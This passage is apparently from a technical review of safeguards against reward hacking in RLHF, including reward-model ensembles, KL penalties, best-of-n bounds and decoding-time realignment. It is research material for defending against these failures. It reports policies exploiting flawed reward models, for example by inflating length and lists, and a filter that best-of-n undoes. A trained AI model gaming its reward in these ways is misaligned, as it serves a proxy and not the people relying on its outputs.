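The Ling Team introduced IcePop in *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, to address the mismatch between the training and generating programs. For each token, IcePop divides the training program's probability by the generating program's, using the same weights in both, and discards the token's gradient if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 5. Ordinary clipping then limits the update. The Ling Team proves that, under certain conditions, the mismatch grows by at least a constant factor per step. At 1% per step, it would double in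 about 70 steps. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that IcePop mostly removes tokens whose ratio is below 0.5. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on another reasoning model, describes similar two-sided masking as critical because the mismatch can crash a run several days in.

None of this evidence concerns reward hacking. In the closest test, Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B against a reward model. DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO and to a higher final level, which could mean better responses or faster exploitation of the reward model. Their Qwen3 models reached a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge. That result doesn't rule out exploitation, because an AI judge also judged favorably the creative writing of the policy that Liu and colleagues had accidentally trained to refuse requests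 and praise its own refusals.

At least one developer has done preference training at this scale with no anchor. After Ring-1T's reasoning stage, the Ling Team used RLHF with GRPO and a KL coefficient of 0 to improve the model's writing, instruction following and safety. The finished model performed well on math and coding benchmarks, but those scores can't show whether an anchor would have made it safer.

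## What do ensembles of reward models guarantee?

An ensemble of reward models protects only against errors that its members don't share. Scoring each response with several models is meant to make the reward harder to exploit, whereas update limits and moving references leave a flawed reward unchanged. In experiments, ensembles have often delayed overoptimization and sometimes allowed a much weaker KL penalty. Neither ensembles nor the newer alternatives have made it safe to let the policy drift from the reference without limit.

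### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules that later studies also use:

- The **mean** works if the models' errors mostly cancel out.
- The **minimum** works if at least one model doesn't overrate the response.
- The **mean minus λ times the variance** works if the models disagree wherever they are wrong.

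The table applies the rules to four invented responses, with five reward models and λ = 0.5.

| Response | True reward | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.5 | 0.5 from all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Exploit that fools all models | 0 | 4 from all | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Excellent but unusual answer | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 1.4 | −1 | 0.68 |

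The mean ranks the first exploit above the ordinary answer, and the other two rules don't. The minimum also rejects the excellent answer because one model gives it a low score. No rule helps when all five models make the same mistake.

Suppose each of five reward models has a 10% chance of overrating a given exploit. All five will overrate it, making the minimum of their scores too high, once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent and once in ten if their errors are fully shared. If a common flaw makes every model overrate one exploit in a hundred, the minimum fails at least 1% of the time, however many models the developer adds. With five models, that is at least a thousand times the independent rate. Training also searches for exploits, so even if the errors are independent, a policy that tried 100,000 different exploits would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that all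 five models overrate.

The mean has the same weakness. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the variance of the average error of J models:

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

where σ² is the variance of one model's error and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. At ρ = 0.5, five models are worth only 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under 2.

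The scores alone provably can't reveal an error that all the models share. If a response's true quality were 3 points lower and every model's error 3 points higher, the scores and the disagreement between models would stay the same. A penalty on variance therefore can't detect the errors that survive averaging.

### Five models that differ by random seed

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They trained five proxy reward models, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments, on the same comparisons for 46,000 AlpacaFarm prompts. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which set the final layer's starting weights and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers also flipped 25% of the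 labels to imitate disagreement between people.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalizing variance showed no overoptimization, but averaging the rewards led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single proxy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in RL. Without a KL penalty (β = 0), taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization in these PPO runs but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping it took β = 0.2, which lowered quality substantially.

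### When the models share their pretraining

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may have learned the same misleading associations. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

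On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. On Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. When the largest reward models chose the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat the SFT model's 90% of the time with a separately pretrained ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 85.3% with a single model. A larger T5 model judged these comparisons, but it had trained on the same preference data as the reward models. PaLM 2, which had not trained on that data, served as a second judge, and its judgments revealed more reward hacking in the RL runs.

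Even separately pretrained models shared some errors, and RL exploited them:

- Lists appeared in about 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data, but in roughly half of the trained policy's responses.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty about close comparisons, but that all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. RL moves a policy into that region when nothing limits its drift. The researchers did use KL penalties of various strengths in their runs, and they regard the penalty and better reward models as complementary.

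AI judges can have the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell.

### An ensemble that did worse than one model

Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with an ensemble that penalized disagreement. The table gives win rates at the end of training. The "single model" column shows results for Dr. GRPO with one reward model.

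| Task | Policy | Before RL | Single model | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
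| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all the summary tasks and better on both AlpacaFarm tasks. With Pythia 1B, it failed even the quality standard.

The gap between 6% and 60% is the largest in the table, but the comparison put the ensemble at a disadvantage. It had only three members, each smaller than the single reward model, and Coste and colleagues had found three members noticeably worse than four or five. Still, an ensemble of three full-size models reached only 5.9%, so member size doesn't explain the failure. The choice of judge doesn't explain it either, because Gemma 3 27B, which wasn't used in training, preferred SignCert-PO by 43.7% to 3.5%.

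SignCert-PO needs only one reward model. As noted earlier, it weights each response by how much that model's final layer would have to change to move the response to the other side of its group's average. The smallest such change is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where A is the response's advantage, h is the vector of features from which the final layer computes the score, and h̄ is the group's average h. The method then multiplies A by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error it guards against.

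Suppose ε is 0.5 and two responses each score 1 point above average. One has fairly typical features, at a distance of 1 from h̄, so Δ is 1 and the multiplier is 0.5. The other has unusual features, at a distance of 4, so Δ is 0.25 and the multiplier is −1. Training makes the second response less likely, even though the reward model gave both the same score. In each batch, the code sets ε so that it reverses the update for a chosen share of the responses, between 10% and 50% in the settings tested.

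A large Δ means that small changes to the final layer would not flip an advantage's sign, but the sign can still be wrong. For example, a reward model that confidently rewards length could give long responses a large Δ. In the Pythia 1B runs, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO, while it fell toward 50% with the baseline. But at β = 0.001 both methods collapsed, and Ono and colleagues conclude that theirs "does not remove the need for KL regularization".

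### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

Running several reward models on every response takes a lot of compute. WARM avoids this by averaging the weights of several reward models fine-tuned from the same initial model, so only the averaged model has to run. Because the models have the same starting point, they are likely to share errors, which averaging can't remove. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the reward models preferred responses with a certain bias, and training with PPO against a WARM model made that bias more common.

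*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) builds the variety of an ensemble into a single model. It copies parts of each layer into eight "experts", one that is always active and seven that specialize during training on preference data. It then merges the experts into one ordinary model by a weighted average that gives the always-active expert a weight of 0.75.

With TinyLlama 1.1B, policies trained on the merged model generally got higher gold scores than policies trained on a WARM model or on ensembles of four models. The gold score still fell after its peak, even though every PPO run had a KL penalty of β = 0.01. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may have missed errors they shared. Fu and Xue describe the merge's benefits as "intended effects rather than guaranteed properties".

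### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Distributionally robust methods replace the handful of models with a set of plausible rewards. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the set contains every reward whose scores for a prompt's responses differ from the proxy's by at most δ in total. For each reward in the set, a policy's regret is the gap between its average reward and that of the best policy for that reward. The method minimizes the worst-case regret, which is the largest regret over the set.

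In the three-response example, the proxy's only error is to score the false answer at 4 instead of 0, so the true reward is in the set when δ is 4. The ideal policy then gives the false answer 75% of the time and the good answer 25%. Its average true reward is 0.5, which is 1.5 below the best possible, so its regret equals the method's worst case. The guarantee holds, but the policy is much worse than the reference, which averages 1.28. Maximizing the worst-case reward instead gives a true reward of 1. The paper proves that the regret method does at least as well as that alternative when the proxy ranks responses correctly, but this proof doesn't cover exploits, which are responses that the proxy ranks too high.

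The practical version adds a bonus to each response's reward and has no KL penalty in the loss. It still measures the KL from the initial policy, because δ grows with it. On dialogue prompts with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gold score rose by 1.43 at its peak, averaged over five seeds. It rose by 1.27 with ordinary GRPO, 1.00 with an ensemble with a disagreement penalty, and 0.94 with an ensemble mean. To get these peak gains, a developer has to know when to stop training. The paper notes that every method can get worse after drifting too far, so its regret bounds compare only policies within a fixed distance of the initial one.

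### What a guarantee without a drift limit would require

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the strongest claim for removing the penalty. Its method repeatedly samples responses from the initial policy, selects those that the current reward model scores highest, and adjusts the reward model to be more pessimistic. The paper argues that the final policy can then maximize this reward greedily, in principle without regularization. But the adjustment uses best-of-n policies, which stay close to the initial policy. At n = 64, their KL from it is at most about 3.2 nats. An RL policy can move much further and find errors that the adjustment did not cover.

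The main theorem in favor of averaging reward models assumes a KL penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that when n reward models are averaged, the reward of the best KL-penalized policy approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/√n, so using a hundred times as many models would cut the shortfall about tenfold. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the models share, so the guarantee can't cover it.

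The three-response example shows why a penalty still matters with an ensemble. Suppose each of five models scores the false answer at either 0 or 4. If two models score it at 4, its mean score is 1.6, below the good answer's 2, so the policy always gives the good answer as β approaches 0. If three models score it at 4, the mean is 2.4 and the policy always gives the false answer. One more mistaken model therefore lowers the true reward from 2 to 0 as β approaches 0, while at β = 1 the true reward is about 1.5 in both cases.

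A guarantee at β = 0 is possible if the ensemble's lowest score never exceeds the true reward for any response the policy might give. The average of this lowest score over the policy's responses is then a lower bound on the policy's average true reward. If that bound exceeds the reference policy's average true reward, the policy is better than the reference, however far it has moved. But the condition must hold even for responses unlike any that people have labeled, and agreement among the models can't establish that it does.

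A weaker, statistical guarantee also needs outside evidence. Afrin and Shihab prove that choosing the response with the highest mean score out of K candidates costs, on average, at most

2 · √(2v · log K)

in true quality compared with choosing the best candidate. Here v measures the spread of the ensemble's average error, which must be light-tailed. If each model's error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, five models with a correlation of 0.5 give a bound of 4.7 points for 100 candidates and 8.1 for a million. The bound extends to a search that learns from earlier scores, as RL does, but only if the errors stay just as well behaved whatever the search has learned. Reward hacking violates that condition.

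Estimating v requires a measure of true quality. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because its noise can't be distinguished from an error shared by all the models. Two measures with independent errors, such as an exact check and a separate judge, can remove that noise from the estimate. Most preference tasks have no exact check, so developers who use an ensemble still need a KL penalty or a stopping point to limit the range of responses on which the reward has to be right.

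## What do best-of-n and mixing at inference guarantee?

Best-of-n sampling and mixing can both limit how far outputs drift from the reference, but neither corrects a flawed reward. Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference. Choosing at random between a trained model and the reference guarantees that a fixed share of responses comes from the reference. Averaging the two models' log-probabilities can reproduce the effect of a stronger KL penalty, but only if the trained model was trained with a KL penalty.

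### The KL of best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest proxy score. To calculate its KL divergence, rank all possible responses by score, and let u be the fraction of the reference's responses that score no higher than a given one. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n · u^(n−1). The KL is the average log of that density:

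KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. The formula gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt, so compute limits alone keep best-of-n fairly close to the reference.

Researchers long treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses and they are equally likely, the KL never exceeds log 2, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice. If no response has a probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats.

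Unlike a KL limit, best-of-n also guarantees that an output with probability q under the reference has a probability of at most n · q, because it can return only outputs that appear among the n draws. With n = 1,000, a one-in-a-billion output can't become more common than one in a million. A KL limit of 5.9 nats would by itself allow the same output to reach about 32%.

### Reward hacking within a bounded KL

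The guarantee is much less useful for errors the reference already makes fairly often. In the three-response example, the reference gives the false answer 1% of the time, and the proxy scores it highest.

| n | KL | False answers | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 1% | 1.28 |
| 8 | 0.96 nats | 8% | 1.79 |
| 45 | 1.81 nats | 36% | 1.27 |
| 100 | 2.72 nats | 63% | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.60 nats | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

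The KL cannot exceed log 100, or about 4.6 nats, but best-of-n is still nearly useless at n = 1,000. At the best n, it reaches a true reward of 1.79, compared with about 1.37 for the best KL-penalized policy. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so once the false answer ranks first, it doesn't matter how much the proxy overrates it.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that as n grows, the average true reward either rises or falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. A developer who can measure true reward can therefore search for the best n. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, does this using a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. In practice, the true scores might come from a stronger judge, which could share the proxy's errors.

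A softer alternative to best-of-n chooses among the n responses at random, favoring those with higher scores. In one experiment, the proxy was inaccurate only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. When n was about 50 or more, the softer rule, with its strength tuned on true reward, achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

Another variant, best-of-Poisson, draws n at random. If each response's reward is its percentile rank, the resulting policy is within 0.007 nats of the best KL-penalized policy with the same average reward. Developers can therefore preview the effect of a KL penalty with such a reward without training anything.

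### How good can selection be?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how much true reward any selection method can guarantee. The answer depends on two quantities from the earlier discussion of preference data. One is ε, the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference's responses. The other is C, the coverage coefficient of the policy that the developer hopes to match. For any method, and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a problem on which the method falls short of that policy by at least

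¼ · √C · ε

With C = 16 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.1. More samples can't remove it, because the reward model doesn't contain the missing information.

Best-of-n can do worse than this limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, its shortfall is at most

C/n + √n · ε

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. In best-of-n, n is the only setting that controls both terms. Even with the best n, the shortfall on some problems is of order ε^(2/3) instead of ε. For ε = 0.001, again ignoring constants, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001.

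The team, which overlaps with the designers of χPO, proposed a sampler that separates the two roles. It gives each response a weight

w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − τ)/β)

where r is the proxy reward, β sets the caution and τ is a threshold. The sampler works in three steps:

- Draw n responses, score them, and find the τ at which their weights average 1.
- Go through a second set of n draws, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight.
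- Return the first accepted response, or one extra draw if the sampler accepts none.

This accept-or-reject procedure approximates the best policy under a χ² penalty, the kind χPO uses in training. The weights grow linearly with reward, whereas a KL penalty makes them grow exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, simulating the KL-penalized policy the same way could therefore take about 22,000 draws.

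If β is about ε/√C, the sampler matches the theoretical limit up to a constant, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. But developers don't know ε or C, so they have to tune β. In the three-response example, the ideal version of the sampler at β = 0.1 has a true reward of 1.55 however many responses it draws. It does worse than the reference when β is below about 0.06.

### Results on math problems

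Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K with n = 8,192. The table gives the relative change in accuracy compared with a single response from the reference, for the smallest and largest of four reward models.

| Reference | Smallest, best-of-n | Smallest, pessimistic | Largest, best-of-n | Largest, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
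| Mistral 7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama 3 3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-n failed the quality standard every time, and the pessimistic sampler avoided this. With the largest, best-of-n did better than the sampler in all four cases, with a clear gap for Mistral. The comparison gave the sampler an advantage, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept n fixed. They found that best-of-n did about as well as the sampler when n was well chosen. The sampler therefore mainly protects against a bad choice of n.

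In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider this sampler too conservative because it restrains all unusual responses alike. Their method instead lowers each response's score according to how unfamiliar the response is to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and treat large prediction errors as a sign that a response is unfamiliar.

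On GSM8K with Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with ordinary best-of-n and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best there, ending at 22.1%. The method can't detect errors that the reward model makes on familiar responses, such as a general preference for length.

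*Best-of-Tails* (2026) proves that best-of-n suits light-tailed rewards and that heavy-tailed rewards need pessimistic, or more cautious, selection, so its method estimates the tail for each prompt and adjusts the selection rule. But pessimism can't always identify the good response. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case in which both candidate responses have a lowest score of zero across the plausible reward functions.

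### A safety filter before best-of-n

Many systems remove unsafe responses with a learned filter and then apply best-of-n to the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, showed that best-of-n can undo much of the filter's benefit. Suppose 1% of the reference's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe response. Best-of-n then returns an unsafe response at least 63% of the time at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. A filter's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the whole system's safety.

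Limiting the coverage coefficient relative to the filtered reference helps. If a share κ of the accepted responses is unsafe, a policy with coefficient C returns an unsafe response with a probability of at most

κ + √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

With κ = 1% and C = 2, the limit is about 11% for any n. Even at C = 1, where the system returns a random accepted response, 1% of responses are still unsafe. Only a better filter or a better reference can reduce that share.

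### Choosing a model at random

Best-of-n needs no training, but a developer who has already trained a policy can mix it with the reference. The simplest way is to use the trained model with probability λ and the reference otherwise, keeping the chosen model for the whole response. If the trained model gives an output with probability p and the reference gives it with probability q, the mixture gives it with probability

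λp + (1 − λ)q

KL divergence is convex, so a mixture's KL from the reference can't exceed the weighted average of its parts' KLs. The reference's KL from itself is zero, so if the trained model has weight λ, the mixture's KL is at most λ times the trained model's. This holds however the developer trained the model, including at β = 0.

The mixture's average true reward is the average of the two models' rewards, weighted by how often each is used. It therefore can't exceed the average reward of the better model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it also can't fall more than λ below the reference's. Mixing protects only weakly against rare harm. If the trained model gives a disastrous output 10% of the time, keeping the rate of that output below one in a million requires using the trained model for fewer than one in 100,000 responses.

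The mixture also gives every response at least 1 − λ times its probability under the reference, so at λ = 0.5 the KL from the reference to the mixture is at most 0.69 nats. KL in this direction was the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. But the mixture doesn't restore lost skills, because half of its responses still come from a model that may have lost them.

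For an agent or a long conversation, the developer should choose the model once at the start. If the developer chooses again before every reply at λ = 0.1, a ten-reply conversation has a 65% chance of using the trained model at least once. Some methods switch between models even within a response. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) proposes a rule meant to improve the trade-off between reward and KL. It samples a token from a DPO model when the KL between that model and the reference at that token exceeds a threshold, and from the reference otherwise. This rule would be backwards as a safety measure because it uses the trained model exactly where that model has changed most.

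### Averaging log-probabilities

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, average the two models' log-probabilities instead. Their method rests on an identity for the best penalized policy, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Call this policy π_β. Up to a constant for each prompt,

exp(r/β) = π_β/π_ref

Retraining with a penalty of β/λ would give a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(λr/β). Replacing exp(r/β) with the ratio above turns this into

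π_ref · (π_β/π_ref)^λ = π_ref^(1−λ) · π_β^λ

The logarithm of the right-hand side is (1 − λ) · log π_ref + λ · log π_β. Averaging the log-probabilities and rescaling therefore gives exactly the policy that retraining at β/λ would give, and it doesn't require knowing the reward. The penalty is twice as strong at λ = 0.5 and half as strong at λ = 2.

In the three-response example, the policy at β = 0.5 has a true reward of 0.72, and the reference has 1.28. Averaging their log-probabilities at λ = 0.5 produces the β = 1 policy, whose true reward of 1.35 is higher than either model's. Choosing between the two models at random gives 1.00.

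Averaging log-probabilities also does more than choosing a model at random to suppress outputs that are rare under the reference. If the trained model gives an output 10% of the time and the reference gives it once in a billion, the average at λ = 0.5 gives it about once in 100,000, provided the models agree on the proportions of everything else. Choosing between the two models with equal probability would give it 5% of the time.

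### When the identity fails

The identity holds only for an exact penalized optimum with a positive β. At β = 0, the new penalty β/λ is also 0 for every λ above 0, so averaging can't add a penalty that was absent from training. In the three-response example, the optimum at β = 0 always gives the false answer, and averaging with any such λ leaves the other answers at zero probability.

A real run at β = 0 stops before that optimum, so averaging still changes the policy's behavior. Under the idealized mirror descent described earlier, where the policy after t updates is proportional to π_ref · exp(ηt · r), averaging at weight λ gives the policy from the earlier update λt. For real optimizers, no theorem establishes which penalty, if any, the average corresponds to.

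A second problem is that the identity applies to whole responses, whereas language models generate one token at a time. Liu and colleagues average the two models' logits at each token, then rescale the resulting probabilities. This method ignores how much the models will disagree later in the response.

Suppose the reference model and the trained model each start a response with A half the time and with B half the time. After A, they continue identically. After B, the reference model writes a good ending half the time, and the trained model almost always does. At λ = 0.5, geometric averaging over whole responses gives A 59% of the time and B with the good ending 41%. Geometric averaging at each token gives each of them 50%, because the models agree on the first token. Matching the whole-response average exactly when sampling token by token would require summing over every possible continuation.

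### Realignment in practice

The approximation worked fairly well in experiments. Liu and colleagues trained T5-Large to summarize Reddit posts at β = 0.1, then compared mixtures with models retrained at values of β from 0.2 to 0.01. When PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts, the mixtures' win rates were generally close to those of the retrained models. The gap widened as λ rose above 1 on a different measure, which is based on whether a model gives the preferred summary a higher likelihood.

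They also used mixing to look for a better penalty for Zephyr-7B, a chat model that its developers had trained with DPO at β = 0.1. Scores on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, stayed near their peak at λ = 0.5, so they retrained the model at β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original. Its GSM8K accuracy was 30.0%, compared with 12.7% for the original and 36.5% for the model before DPO. The stronger penalty recovered most of the lost math ability with only a small drop in chat quality.

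Moving toward the reference can make a model less safe, because it weakens any refusals the model learned from preference training. Before DPO, Zephyr gave instructions when asked how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 1/6, its response condemned the crime but still offered a general overview, and at λ = 1 it warned against the idea. At λ = 10, the response began to lose coherence.

### Averaging weights, and the cost of two models

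Mixing log-probabilities requires running both models, which roughly doubles decoding time and memory. A developer can avoid this by retraining at the chosen strength, as with Zephyr. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to imitate the mixture, and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) tries to build the adjustment into one model without retraining or distillation.

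Averaging the two models' weights also produces a single model, which adds no overhead at inference. *Rewarded soups* (2023) found that this works even between policies that RL had trained on different rewards, although a network's outputs don't depend linearly on its weights. The identity above doesn't apply to averaged weights, so we can't use it to find which penalty strength, if any, they correspond to. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), averaging a 3-billion-parameter model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off between reward and forgetting among many methods. The paper's theoretical explanation is that averaging makes features more diverse in layers where tasks rely on overlapping features. However, Liu and colleagues found that averaging weights did worse on MT-Bench than averaging logits.

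Averaging weights can also adjust how much a model exploits a flawed reward. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained one coding model with a loose reward, which tolerated slow programs, and another with a strict one. Averaging their weights produced intermediate behavior, and extrapolating past the strict model reduced slow programs further. But stricter rewards also led to more incorrect programs on problems near the limit of the model's ability, and extrapolation continued this trade-off.

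Best-of-n and mixing protect users only while the developer controls how the system runs. Anyone who holds the weights can skip either step. Without best-of-n, they are running the reference, which developers trusted from the start. If they skip mixing, they can run the trained policy alone, and nothing keeps it near the reference if the developer trained it at β = 0.
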